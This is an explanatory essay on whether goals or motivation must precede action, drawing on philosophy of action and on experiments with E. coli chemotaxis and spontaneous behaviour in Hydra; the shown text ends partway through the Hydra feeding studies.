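# Goals and motivation as prerequisites for action in simple organisms and machines

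## What it means to need a goal before acting

An agent is a being that can act, and on a common view its goal comes before its action. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because they want a glass of water, and would otherwise have stayed in their chair. Philosophers of action ask whether this order holds for everything that acts. The question also comes up in biology and robotics, where the agents are much simpler than people.

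Simple cases do not fit very well with the common view that goals are what make agents act. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system in which to hold a plan, yet it swims even in plain water, where there is no food to swim towards. A chat program can write an essay, plan a holiday or describe goals in as much detail as anyone likes, but it does nothing until someone writes to it. If goals started action, one might expect the program, rather than the bacterium, to act without prompting.

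### Three claims

People who say that action needs a goal may mean quite different things, and so may people who deny it.

The most demanding version, which can be called the goal-first claim, is that every action needs a represented goal. A represented goal is a state of affairs that the agent encodes internally and uses to choose or correct what it does. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a person who intends to run the Boston marathon. The goal is a mental state that steers the runner towards behaviour likely to get them round the course and away from behaviour that is not.

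The motivation-first claim is weaker. It holds that an agent can act without a represented goal but not without motivation, meaning an internal state that changes whether, how much or towards what the agent acts in the same surroundings. Motivation can be diffuse, raising or lowering activity in general without specifying any outcome. For example, a person who paces the room while waiting for a phone call is not trying to reach the far wall, but some internal state made them get up and move.

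On the steering-only claim, an activity can start without a goal or a motivation, and goals direct it later. This depends on distinguishing initiation, which is the start of an activity, from steering, which is whatever makes an activity already under way go one way rather than another. For example, a boat with its engine running moves whether or not anyone is holding the tiller, and the person at the tiller affects only where it ends up.

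One clear case of action without a represented goal would refute the goal-first claim but not the motivation-first claim. Supporting the steering-only claim requires a rarer kind of case, in which activity starts without any motivation. Because the steering-only claim is about what is possible, someone can accept it for bacteria and still think that most of what people do begins with wanting something.

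A defender of the goal-first claim can say that a swimming bacterium moves but does not *act*. Philosophers do use the word narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action begins with the contrast between what merely happens to people and what they genuinely do. So the dispute is partly about what makes a movement an action, and the two main answers differ on where the goal is located.

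### Desire as part of the cause

The belief-desire account is often called Humean, after David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Its best-known modern version is in Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). As Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Davidson held that a person does something intentionally only if a "primary reason" caused it. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action has that property. For example, someone flips a switch because they favour lighting the room and believe that flipping the switch will light it, and the belief alone would not lead them to flip it.

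Davidson's list of attitudes includes urges and promptings as well as moral views and economic prejudices, so an urge to do something, with hardly any object, might qualify. This brings his account somewhat closer to the motivation-first claim. A simple organism would have more trouble meeting the belief requirement, because the belief has to be about that very action.

Causes have to be events, but wanting a lit room is a state that may last all evening. Davidson therefore took the cause of an action to be the onset of a state, and the onset of either the desire or the belief was enough. A person might have wanted light for an hour before noticing the switch and flipping it. The desire is still part of the cause, but only the belief is new when the action starts. So even a theory built around desire does not require a goal to arise just before the action.

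According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the standard theory explains intentional action first and treats other actions as derived from it, as when someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar they didn't know was there. The entry suggests that the theory may describe one central kind of agency and leave room for more basic kinds. Its example is the "minimal agency" that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which a bacterium has because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and keeps itself alive. On their view, the bacterium has the goal of continuing to exist, although nothing inside it represents that goal, and artificial systems do not qualify because they have no metabolism to maintain.

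A few philosophers make a stronger claim about people. Carl Ginet and Timothy O'Connor argue that an agent can begin an action for no reason and with no prior intent. On their view, reasons may strongly influence what the agent does, but the power to start is separate from those reasons. This is close to the steering-only claim. The usual objection, which goes back to C. D. Broad in 1952, is that this view doesn't explain the timing of an action. If no event in the agent caused the action, it is hard to say why it began now and not five minutes ago.

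### Guidance, whatever set the movement off

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objects that causal theories explain what makes a movement an action by events that may be over before the body moves. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, quotes his complaint that these theories allow the conditions that make something an action to lapse at the moment the agent starts. Frankfurt held that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is happening. Whether an agent guides movements, he wrote, "is not a matter of their antecedents".

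His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity. The driver is satisfied with the speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready and able to step in.

Guidance in this sense requires a mechanism that would correct the movement if something pushed it off course, and the guidance must belong to the agent as a whole, not just to a part of it. When a person's pupils widen in fading light, a local process in the eye controls the change, and the person has done nothing. Frankfurt thought that spiders could meet this standard. He saw the same difference between a spider walking across a table and a spider whose legs a child moves with strings as between a person raising an arm and having someone lift it. If he was right, the difference cannot depend on abilities that spiders lack.

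This is why the account separates initiation from steering. One can decide whether a movement is an action without knowing what set it off. Conversely, a desire and a fitting belief can cause a movement that is not an action. In Davidson's own problem case, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. Di Nucci takes the missing element to be control, which the coasting driver has even though no desire supplies the motion.

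Alfred Mele defends the causal theory by describing an intention as a state that initiates an action and also sustains and guides it. Aguilar doubts that this has yet met Frankfurt's challenge, though he is optimistic that some causal account can. Mele's account may well be right about people, but it does not follow that a single state both initiates and guides a fly's actions.

Frankfurt's account doesn't prove the steering-only claim either. It defines action without requiring a prior desire, but every guided movement may still in fact begin with some motivation. Guidance may also require some sort of goal, since a correction has to be towards something.

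### What it takes to have a goal

How much of a goal this requires depends on the ethologist David McFarland's distinction between goal-achieving, goal-seeking and goal-directed systems. McFarland contributed to *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. He took the most sceptical position, questioning whether the study of animal behaviour needs the idea of goal-directedness at all.

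A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour once it reaches the end state, but its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. An example is an animal that wanders until it bumps into food, then stops to eat. A goal-seeking system reliably reaches a particular end state without containing a representation of it. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because of the forces on it. A goal-directed system contains a representation of the end state and uses it to guide its behaviour. Central heating is a simple example, if a thermostat's setting counts as a representation. The system compares the room's temperature with the setting and fires the furnace when the room is too cold.

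Only a goal-directed system has what the goal-first claim requires, and it can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is goal-directed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that takes long detours to reach its prey, even when the detour puts the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, although it appears to scan the ground and plan a route. The rule gives it a direction at each moment and happens to lead to the prey.

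Psychologists have a better test for goals than watching an animal. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unattractive. A rat that keeps pressing does so from habit. If it stops, the usual conclusion, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* traces to Anthony Dickinson, is that the rat had represented the food as its goal. This is decent evidence that the goal was behind the pressing, but weaker evidence that activity in general requires a goal, since a rat that stops pressing presumably does something else. No test fully removes the difficulty of distinguishing one goal from a more specific one, such as food from food in a particular corner. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that this difficulty affects researchers who examine a system's internal states as much as those who only observe its behaviour.

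A behaviour's evolved benefit is not the same as its goal. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, which one can test with lamps, while its function is something correlated with light. Okasha thinks the likely function is avoiding predators. Similarly, swimming in plain water could benefit a bacterium even if nothing in the cell represents that benefit.

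McFarland held that not even human behaviour is goal-directed, and that natural selection has made us believe otherwise. Okasha suspects that McFarland did not believe in mental representations. If McFarland was right, the claim that action requires a prior goal has a serious problem, because it would imply that nobody has ever acted.

### When motivation is true by definition

The motivation-first claim, by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy. In 1991 McFarland defined motivation in an automaton, whether animal or machine, as the aspect of its total state that determines its behaviour. By this definition a wind-up clock has motivation, because its total state includes the tension of the spring and the position of the gears, which determine how the hands move. So does every other automaton that does anything, since its behaviour depends on its internal state. No experiment on a bacterium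 could therefore support or count against the motivation-first claim under this definition.

McFarland had a richer notion of motivation for agents with some control over themselves, whose motivational state includes an evaluation of the likely consequences of their possible actions. Most simple organisms probably lack such a state, which is close to a represented goal. The claim that action requires motivation is worth arguing about only under an intermediate definition, where motivation is a state that can vary while the ability to act stays the same. Hunger fits this definition, since a hungry rat and a full one can both press a lever. A bacterium without energy stops swimming because it has lost the ability to swim, so this is not evidence that action requires motivation.

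### Active is not the same as self-starting

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the best-known attempt to sort animals and machines on one scale. It classifies only a thing's behaviour, defined as any change in the thing relative to its surroundings, and sets aside what is inside it.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first divided behaviour into active and passive. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy; a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, but they did not think it made everything purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose but does not move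 towards a final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own.

Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the movement along the way. The torpedo uses feedback, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before any correction could reach the muscles. Feedback can also fail when the rest of the system works. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, can decide to lift a glass of water and begin to do it, but they cannot steer the movement properly. The hand swings more and more widely on the way to the mouth, and the water spills.

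The 1943 scheme oddly classes both the bacterium and the chat program as active. The bacterium burns its own fuel, although its swimming in plain water would seem to count as purposeless. The chat program gets its energy from the power supply, not from the message that someone types. (The line between active and passive is not sharp. The forum essay *The Teleological Mechanism* raises the question of whether a plant is passive because it lives on sunlight or active because it uses stored energy.) The bacterium starts by itself and the program waits for a message, but the scheme doesn't capture this difference because none of its divisions concerns what starts the behaviour.

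The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a related criticism. According to Okasha, Mayr thought that feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that the essential thing is the mechanism that starts it. Mayr believed this mechanism was a program written in the genes. Okasha finds that hard to reconcile with how much gene activity depends on the surroundings, and he seems right, but the need to explain what starts the process does not depend on Mayr's answer.

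### Four questions to ask of any case

An outside signal, such as a typed message, can start activity. Activity can also be spontaneous, meaning that no change in the surroundings triggers it, or default, meaning that the system's construction keeps it running unless something stops it. Looking for what started default activity is a little misleading.

What steers it? A represented goal can do this, but so can feedback with no representation behind it, and some activity has no steering.

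To find out which internal state alters a behaviour, researchers have to keep the surroundings the same while the state varies, as when they compare a hungry rat with a full one. Otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from the surroundings.

Removing a motivational state can help show what it contributes to action. If the activity continues but loses its direction, the state was only steering it. If the activity no longer starts on its own but a strong enough stimulus still triggers it, the state helped start it, and this result best supports the claim that motivation must come before action. If even a strong stimulus produces nothing, the experimenter may only have damaged the machinery or cut off its energy supply.

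## E. coli: swimming with and without a food gradient

Biologists were already arguing in the early 1900s about what makes simple organisms move. Loeb (1906), in *The Dynamics of Living Matter*, treated their movements as tropisms, a term borrowed from botany, where it describes plants bending towards light. In his account, if light or a chemical acts more strongly on one side of an animal, one side of its body works harder than the other, and the animal turns until both sides receive the same stimulation. Loeb considered this movement forced, so in his view a moth that flies into a candle has no interest in the flame.

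Jennings disagreed in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), which came out in the same year and the same Columbia University series as Loeb's book. One of its headings reads "Activity does not require Present External Stimulation". In 1904 Jennings had begun publishing tests of whether the reactions of simple organisms fit the tropism scheme, starting with reactions to heat and cold. Often the reactions did not fit. A *Paramecium* (a single-celled swimmer much larger than a bacterium) is already swimming when it meets something harmful. It then backs up, turns towards a fixed side of its body regardless of where the stimulus came from, and sets off again, repeating this until it gets clear.

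*E. coli* is a good test of who was right, because biologists now know most of the steps by which a chemical outside the cell changes how the cell swims.

### From protons to a change of direction

*E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating about six thin helical filaments called flagella, each driven by a motor at its base. The cell's metabolism pumps protons out through the inner membrane, and the protons turn the motors as they flow back in. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives figures of about 1,000 protons per revolution and 6,000 revolutions per minute. Swimming is a default activity because the motors need no signal to start and turn for as long as the protons flow.

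When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, jerking about on the spot. The next run goes in a new direction. The cell cannot steer, so it can influence where it ends up only by changing how often it tumbles.

Receptors in the membrane affect how often the cell tumbles. One kind binds the amino acid serine, another binds aspartate, and others detect sugars or short chains of amino acids. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches a phosphate group to itself and then passes it to a small protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors, binds to them and makes clockwise rotation more likely. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate. When serine binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active,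 less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell runs for longer before it tumbles.

Without a slower process called sensory adaptation, the length of a run would depend on how much serine there was, not on whether the amount was rising. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Once the number of methyl groups has adjusted to the new concentration, tumbling returns to roughly its usual rate. Adaptation gives the cell a short memory because the methyl groups still reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago.

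Berg's group measured the memory by fixing cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the whole body. They then gave the cells brief pulses of aspartate. Counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about a second, then less likely than normal for about three seconds, before returning to normal. The rise and the dip were the same size. In effect, the cell's behaviour depends on the average concentration over the past second minus the average over the three seconds before that, so a steady concentration has no net effect. Mutants without CheR and CheB do not show the dip.

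A bacterium compares concentrations over time because it is too small to compare them between its two ends. In a typical gradient, the concentrations at its front and back differ by about one part in 10,000. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated the comparison over time in 1972, in a paper reprinted in Lecuit's Collège de France course *Cellular Motility*. They mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform solution into another within a fifth of a second. Bacteria transferred to a solution with more serine swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for up to five minutes. Those transferred to a solution with less serine tumbled constantly for about 12 seconds.

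These bacteria were observed when their surroundings were uniform and no longer changing, so the difference in behaviour came from inside the cells. The methyl groups therefore count as motivation in a loose sense, but they affect only how often a moving cell turns, and they record what the cell has just swum through rather than what it lacks.

### Following one bacterium at a time

A swimming bacterium leaves a microscope's field of focus in a fraction of a second. Howard Berg solved this problem in 1971 with a microscope that moved the chamber holding the bacterium to keep it in view. When light detectors registered that the bacterium had drifted off centre, the instrument shifted the chamber to bring it back. A record of those shifts gave the bacterium's path in three dimensions.

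In 1972 Berg and Douglas Brown used the microscope on cells they had washed and put into a salt solution without food or attractants. They tracked 35 ordinary ("wild-type") bacteria for a total of 20 minutes, as well as two kinds of mutant. The averages were as follows.

| Strain | Speed (µm/s) | Run (s) | Tumble (s) | Turn between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type | 14.2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 68° |
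| Uncoordinated mutant | 14.4 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 74° |
| Mutant that ignores attractants (*cheC*) | 20.0 | 6.3 | 0.10 | 33° |

The wild-type cells ran for a little under a second, tumbled for about a seventh of a second, and ran again. Their turns averaged less than the 90° expected of wholly random turns, so each new direction was somewhat biased towards the old one. Runs ended at random, with the same chance of ending in the next instant however long they had already lasted, and no change in the solution triggered the runs or the tumbles. Jennings was right, at least for this organism, that activity does not need a present stimulus. Turner, Ping and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing Flagella while Tracking Bacteria*, found nearly the same statistics whatever the cells' shape, length and number of flagella, although cells from swarms rarely tumbled.

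Berg and Brown then inserted a fine tube of serine or aspartate, which leaked out and formed a gradient. In the aspartate gradient, runs that took a cell towards the tube lasted 1.07 seconds on average and runs away from it lasted 0.80 seconds. For serine the figures were 2.19 and 1.40 seconds. (Serine lengthens runs even when it is evenly spread, which is why both figures are high.)

Runs up the gradient were longer than the concentration alone would predict, while runs down it were about as long as in a uniform solution. In 1901 Jennings and a colleague had watched bacteria swim past the mouth of a tube of attractant and then turn back, and later researchers generally assumed that bacteria avoid poorer regions. Berg and Brown found no such avoidance at the concentrations they used. Berg called *E. coli* an "optimist" because it swam down the gradient just as it would with no gradient at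 all. The angle of a turn did not depend on where the tube was, so the cells were not aiming for it.

E. coli's response to a food gradient is hard to reconcile with Loeb's tropisms, because the gradient never turns the cell toward the food. It is a fairly pure case of goal-seeking without representation. A population of bacteria reliably gathers near the food, but the only relevant information in each cell is a trace of whether the last few seconds were better than the ones before.

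### How far random swimming takes a cell

Random swimming carries a cell a surprisingly long way. Over long periods a cell that runs and tumbles spreads like a diffusing molecule, so the average of its squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time. In three dimensions that average is 6Dt, where t is the time and D is the diffusion coefficient:

D = v²τ / [3(1 − α)]

Here v is the swimming speed, τ is the average duration of a run in seconds, and α is the average cosine of the angle between consecutive runs.

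The formula comes from adding up runs. Because run times are random in the way just described, the average squared length of a run is 2v²τ². A time t contains about t/τ runs. If each run's direction were independent of the last, the squared lengths would add up to 2v²τt, and setting this equal to 6Dt gives D = v²τ/3. But on average a fraction α of a run's direction carries over to the next run, α² to the one after that, and so on. Summing this series divides the result by 1 − α.

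For the wild-type cells, v is 14.2 and τ is 0.86. The cosine of 68° is 0.37, but the angles vary widely, which brings the average cosine down to about 0.33. D is therefore 14.2² × 0.86 / (3 × 0.67), or about 86 square micrometres per second. BioNumbers' *Changes in direction from run to run* lists a later measurement of 58° for the average turn, which would raise D to about 96. The formula leaves out the pauses for tumbling and the slight bending of runs, both of which lower D a little.

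With D at 86, a cell typically ends up about 180 micrometres from its starting point after a minute, although it has swum more than 700. After an hour it is about 1.4 millimetres away. A dead cell of the same size, moved only by collisions with water molecules, would end up about 0.07 millimetres away in that hour. Undirected swimming could well help a bacterium by taking it to places where there may be a gradient to follow, but the calculation does not include food.

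A small change in tumbling is enough to turn this spreading into travel. With aspartate, runs last 0.80 seconds on average down the gradient and 1.07 seconds up it, so a cell ends 1.25 runs per second of running on the way down and 0.93 on the way up, about a quarter fewer. A cell heading in a random upward direction moves up the gradient at half its swimming speed on average, or 7.1 micrometres per second. One upward run and one downward run together therefore gain 7.1 × (1.07 − 0.80), or about 1.9 micrometres. They take 2.15 seconds, including two tumbles, so the cell drifts towards the aspartate at about 0.9 micrometres per second. Berg and Brown calculated the same drift speed by a slightly different method, and about 2.0 micrometres per second for serine. Berg later simulated 100 cells climbing a gradient for ten minutes each, and they drifted at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8%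 of their swimming speed.

At 0.9 micrometres per second, drift moves the average cell 53 micrometres in a minute, and random spreading along the same line is about twice that, so an observer who watched one cell for a minute might well miss the bias. Over an hour, if the gradient extended far enough, drift would move the average cell 3.2 millimetres, while random spreading would be only 0.8 millimetres.

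### Mutants that swim but cannot steer

*E. coli* cells that cannot follow a food gradient still swim, which suggests that reaching food is not what makes them swim. In 1967, John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl isolated 40 such mutants. Ordinary cells placed on soft agar containing amino acids spread outwards in rings, because they use up the food around them and follow the resulting gradient. None of the mutants formed rings, but all 40 had normal flagella and swam, and they spread several millimetres overnight by random swimming alone. The team studied one mutant more closely and found that it grew normally and ate the serine around it but never moved towards more.

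The mutants in Berg and Brown's table also swam. The *cheC* mutant, which ignores attractants in general, swam faster than the wild type and ran about seven times as long between tumbles. A mutant with a narrower defect, an inability to detect serine, swam essentially like the wild type in plain solution.

In the most thorough removal, Berg's group deleted the four best-studied receptors along with CheA, CheY, CheZ, CheR, CheB and a linking protein, CheW, to make what he calls "gutted" cells. The motors still turn without this steering system, but only counterclockwise, so the cells swim without tumbling. Putting back the aspartate receptor with CheW, CheA and CheY restores a response to aspartate.

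Swimming does stop when the energy runs out. Armstrong and colleagues sealed bacteria under glass with a few air bubbles. Once the oxygen was gone, both the mutants and their parents stopped, except that the parents gathered near the bubbles and kept moving there. The cells that stopped did so because they had lost the ability to swim, not because they lacked a motive.

If swimming is an action, these results count against the goal-first claim. It is less clear whether they support the steering-only claim, because swimming in *E. coli* has no clear beginning. A cell swims once it has working motors and energy, and when it divides, its daughters inherit flagella that may already be turning. A defender of the motivation-first claim can fairly reply that a bacterium never has to solve the problem of starting to move, so it cannot show how an animal at rest starts moving without a motive.

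### A bacterium's version of hunger

The defender might also say that the cell has something like hunger, which experiments on receptors would miss. For a long time the evidence was against this. In 1969 Adler showed that *E. coli* moves towards some chemicals it cannot use. Mutants without the enzymes for digesting the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The cells also ignored some good foods, including glycerol and pyruvate. Adler concluded that the cell detects the chemicals themselves, not the energy it gets from them.

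*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how this became the standard view and why it is incomplete. Other researchers have since observed *E. coli* moving towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler used. The cells also move towards oxygen only if they can use it. Biologists call such behaviour energy taxis, meaning movement that depends on the cell's own energy production.

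The effect is stronger in *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium. It ignores chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot digest. If researchers block its ability to digest one food, it stops moving towards that food but still moves towards others. When it has another usable food, around it or stored inside it, it stops responding to all the attractants researchers have tried. The case of stored food comes close to comparing a hungry rat with a full one, since the cell's reserves can change while its surroundings stay the same. This is the best evidence in bacteria for an internal need that changes behaviour.

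Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how little machinery this requires. Their simulated bacterium has no receptors and no CheY. Its metabolism is reduced to a catalyst that makes more of itself from two resources, one for material and one for energy. The catalyst also slowly breaks down. The probability of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst, so a well-fed cell tumbles on the spot and a starving one runs. These simulated cells collect where the resources are. The model is a proof of concept and does not establish whether real cells work this way.

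The model also assumes that a simulated cell is always moving, either running or tumbling. The cell's metabolism determines only the balance between the two, so hunger makes the cell leave but does not switch on its motor.

Over a longer period, metabolic state may influence whether *E. coli* has flagellar motors at all. The cell builds its flagella only after a master set of genes switches on, and one of the signals for this is cyclic AMP, which becomes more plentiful when glucose runs short. It would be a stretch to call this a motive for swimming, but it is the closest *E. coli* comes to having an internal need start its activity.

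Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simulated cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their own metabolism, and found situations in which each kind fails to keep itself alive. A simple switch was enough to combine the two responses. Real *E. coli* seems to have both.

### Is the bacterium an agent?

E. coli's swimming bears on the goal-first claim only if it counts as action, and many biologists prefer not to call it that. According to the John Templeton Foundation (2023), the predominant tendency in modern biology is to deny any need to invoke agency in cells and bacteria. The chain from serine to CheY to the motor gives this view some support, since it accounts for each change of direction without an agent.

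In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), Tyler Burge argues that action requires much less than belief and desire. On his account, behaviour is an action if it serves a function for the organism, belongs to the organism as a whole and comes from its central capacities for behaviour. The organism does not have to represent anything. The natural norms of the title are standards of doing well or badly that apply to an organism whether or not it can grasp them.

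Swimming moves the whole cell and generally benefits it, so it meets much of this description. The word "central" is harder to apply, because the motors on a single cell do not switch direction together. CheY only changes each motor's odds of switching, and forces between the filaments in the water outside the cell pull them into a bundle. But receptors all over the cell feed into the same supply of CheY, which reaches every motor. The case for whole-cell agency is therefore stronger for steering than for propulsion, because each motor would keep running on its own.

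A common objection to such broad definitions is that they would include thermostats, which also act on the result of a comparison. Burge can reply that a thermostat is not an organism, but he would then need to explain why being an organism matters.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for minimal agency. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity according to norms. A bacterium meets the first condition by making its own membrane and replacing its own parts, whereas a thermostat fails it because people decide which parts belong to it and what it is for. The thermostat's norms also come from people, so heating a room to 40 degrees is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat. A bacterium that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings badly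 dies.

The definition does not require life, so a machine that built and maintained itself could qualify. However, it fits some of *E. coli*'s behaviour awkwardly. A mutant that swims towards galactose it cannot digest is regulating its movement by a chemical signal that does not help keep it alive. On its own, that circuit looks rather like a thermostat that evolved inside a cell that is an agent for other reasons. Energy taxis fits the definition better because the state of the cell's own metabolism changes how it moves.

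A change in the room's temperature starts the thermostat's activity, but the bacterium's motors are already turning before there is any difference in food concentration to detect.

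## Hydra and the fruit fly: movement without a stimulus

Unlike *E. coli*, animals with nervous systems rest, and some start moving again when nothing around them has changed. Two well-studied examples are *Hydra*, a freshwater polyp with one of the simplest known nervous systems, and the fruit fly *Drosophila*.

### How neurons start by themselves

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane and fires when that voltage passes a threshold. Most neurons need signals from other cells to reach it, but a pacemaker cell reaches it on its own because its membrane lets a small current leak in. The current raises the voltage until the cell fires, then the voltage drops and the cycle repeats. Cells in the heart start each beat in much the same way.

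A rhythm can also come from the way neurons connect. If two neurons inhibit each other and each weakens as it keeps firing, they fire alternately, even if neither would produce a rhythm alone. A circuit that produces rhythmic movement without rhythmic input is called a central pattern generator.

The pond snail *Lymnaea* sometimes makes feeding movements, rasping with its mouth, when there is no food. *Distributed network organization underlying feeding behavior in the mollusk Lymnaea* reports that starved snails make more of these spontaneous movements than well-fed ones, but both respond to sugar equally well. When researchers take out the brain and record from it in a dish, brains from hungry snails are still more likely to produce fast bouts of the feeding rhythm. A neuron called N3t fires steadily and inhibits the rhythm, and hunger seems to work partly through it. So an activity can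 start without a stimulus and still depend on motivation.

Other systems start activity by amplifying tiny differences. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The rule involves no randomness, but two starting numbers that differ by a millionth usually give unrelated results after about 20 steps, because the difference roughly doubles each time. The rule is nonlinear, meaning that its output does not change in proportion to its input, but many nonlinear systems are stable. A brain with similarly unstable dynamics could turn a slight fluctuation in a few cells into a movement of the whole body.

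### Hydra's separate networks

*Hydra* is a tube up to about 1.5 centimetres long, with a mouth and tentacles at one end and a sticky foot at the other. It has no brain. Its few hundred to few thousand neurons form two nets, one in the outer layer of the body and one in the inner layer. *A new look at the architecture and dynamics* found that the two nets do not touch. It also cites a 1976 study in which polyps without nerve cells neither moved nor caught prey. That result shows that neurons help produce movement, but not that *Hydra* needs a motive to move.

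In *Non-overlapping neural networks in Hydra vulgaris*, Dupre and Yuste (2017) bred animals whose neurons glow more brightly when they fire. They placed each transparent polyp between two sheets of glass a tenth of a millimetre apart and filmed essentially all of its neurons at once, in some cases for more than an hour. They found three large networks with no neurons in common, and the neurons within each network fired together. One network, CB, fired when the animal contracted into a ball, which it did in bursts about every 4.4 minutes. The other two, RP1 and RP2, fired on average every 167 and 143 seconds, without a stimulus and often without visible movement. A smaller network under the tentacles became active when the animal nodded.

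There is fairly good evidence that neurons start the contractions. *A single neuron subset governs a single coactive neuron circuit* identified two groups of neurons in which almost every cell fired at once before a contraction. The contractions are also unlikely to be responses to an unnoticed touch, because *Multiple neuronal networks coordinate Hydra mechanosensory behavior* (Badhiwala, Primack and colleagues, 2021) found different patterns of activity in spontaneous contractions and in contractions after a touch.

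The case for RP1 is weaker. When Dupre and Yuste shone light on animals that had spent the night in the dark, the animals stretched, but RP1 became active only after the stretching had begun. Dupre and Yuste suggest that the rhythmic networks collect information and that other cells, perhaps in the skin, trigger the movement. A rhythm that the nervous system generates by itself therefore does not necessarily start an action.

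More recent work links RP2 to an internal need. Water builds up in *Hydra*'s gut cavity, and the animal expels it through its mouth. *Discoveries and innovations in cnidarian biology at Cnidofest 2024* (2025) reports that Wataru Yamamoto recorded RP2 firing just before each expulsion and stopping immediately afterwards. The animal shrinks by 15% within ten seconds. Expulsions happen about every two hours, but not when the water outside contains more dissolved material. Destroying RP2 neurons with a laser reduced spontaneous contractions. A build-up of water inside the animal probably triggers the expulsion, which would seem spontaneous to someone who watched only the surroundings.

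### Does a meal change what Hydra does?

Han, Taralova and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive machine learning analysis of Hydra behavior*, trained a program to recognise what a polyp was doing in each five-second clip of film. They used it to measure how much time the animals spent on six basic behaviours: staying still, stretching, bending, contracting, swaying the body and swaying the tentacles. They compared animals in light and darkness, small and large animals, and two species. They also compared animals fed three times a week with "starved" animals fed once a week.

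Han and colleagues found smaller differences than they had expected. Neither light nor feeding significantly changed how long the animals spent on any of the six behaviours, although well-fed animals varied less in how much they stretched. Large animals stretched for 17% of the time and small ones for 22%. The two species differed somewhat more. The researchers concluded that *Hydra* has a stable basic repertoire, perhaps made up of "housekeeping" movements that it needs in all conditions.

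The feeding comparison involved only six starved and seven well-fed animals, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The program was right about 87% of the time on new clips of the polyps it had trained on, but only 59% on three others, even when it could give more than one answer. Han and colleagues reply that a method too crude to detect differences would not have distinguished the two species.

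Hunger had much larger effects in work that Christoph Giez, Thomas Bosch and colleagues published in 2024. Giez's earlier doctoral thesis, *Neuronal circuits and behavior of Hydra in the context of the metaorganism* (2023), compared polyps that had just eaten a large meal of brine shrimp with polyps that had not eaten for ten days. The fed polyps contracted less often for about eight hours. The hungry ones somersaulted about once an hour, while the fed ones hardly ever did. *Hydra* travels by somersaulting, in which it bends over, attaches its head end and swings its foot to a new place. Hungry polyps also let go and floated at the surface. For up to ten hours after the meal, fed polyps barely responded to glutathione, a chemical food signal that normally makes *Hydra* open its mouth. Two hours in glutathione without food had only small effects, so the change seems to require real food.

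Fed animals moved their bodies slightly more than hungry ones did, so they were not simply less active. Hunger in *Hydra* therefore makes travelling more likely and some other movement less likely, rather than acting purely as diffuse motivation.

The two studies mostly measured different things. Han and colleagues left somersaults out of their comparison and measured time spent, whereas Giez counted events. Both studies measured contractions, but Han and colleagues compared weekly feeding schedules, while Giez looked at the hours after a meal. In Giez's experiments, contractions were back to normal after about a day, which probably explains why Han and colleagues saw no difference between schedules.

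In *Whole-Body Imaging of Neural and Muscle Activity during Behavior in Hydra vulgaris*, Yamamoto and Yuste (2020) fed some polyps four shrimp a day for a week and tested them after a day without food. These polyps contracted less than animals on less food, as Giez's did, but they detached their feet more often. It isn't clear why heavy feeding would increase travel in this study and nearly stop it in Giez's.

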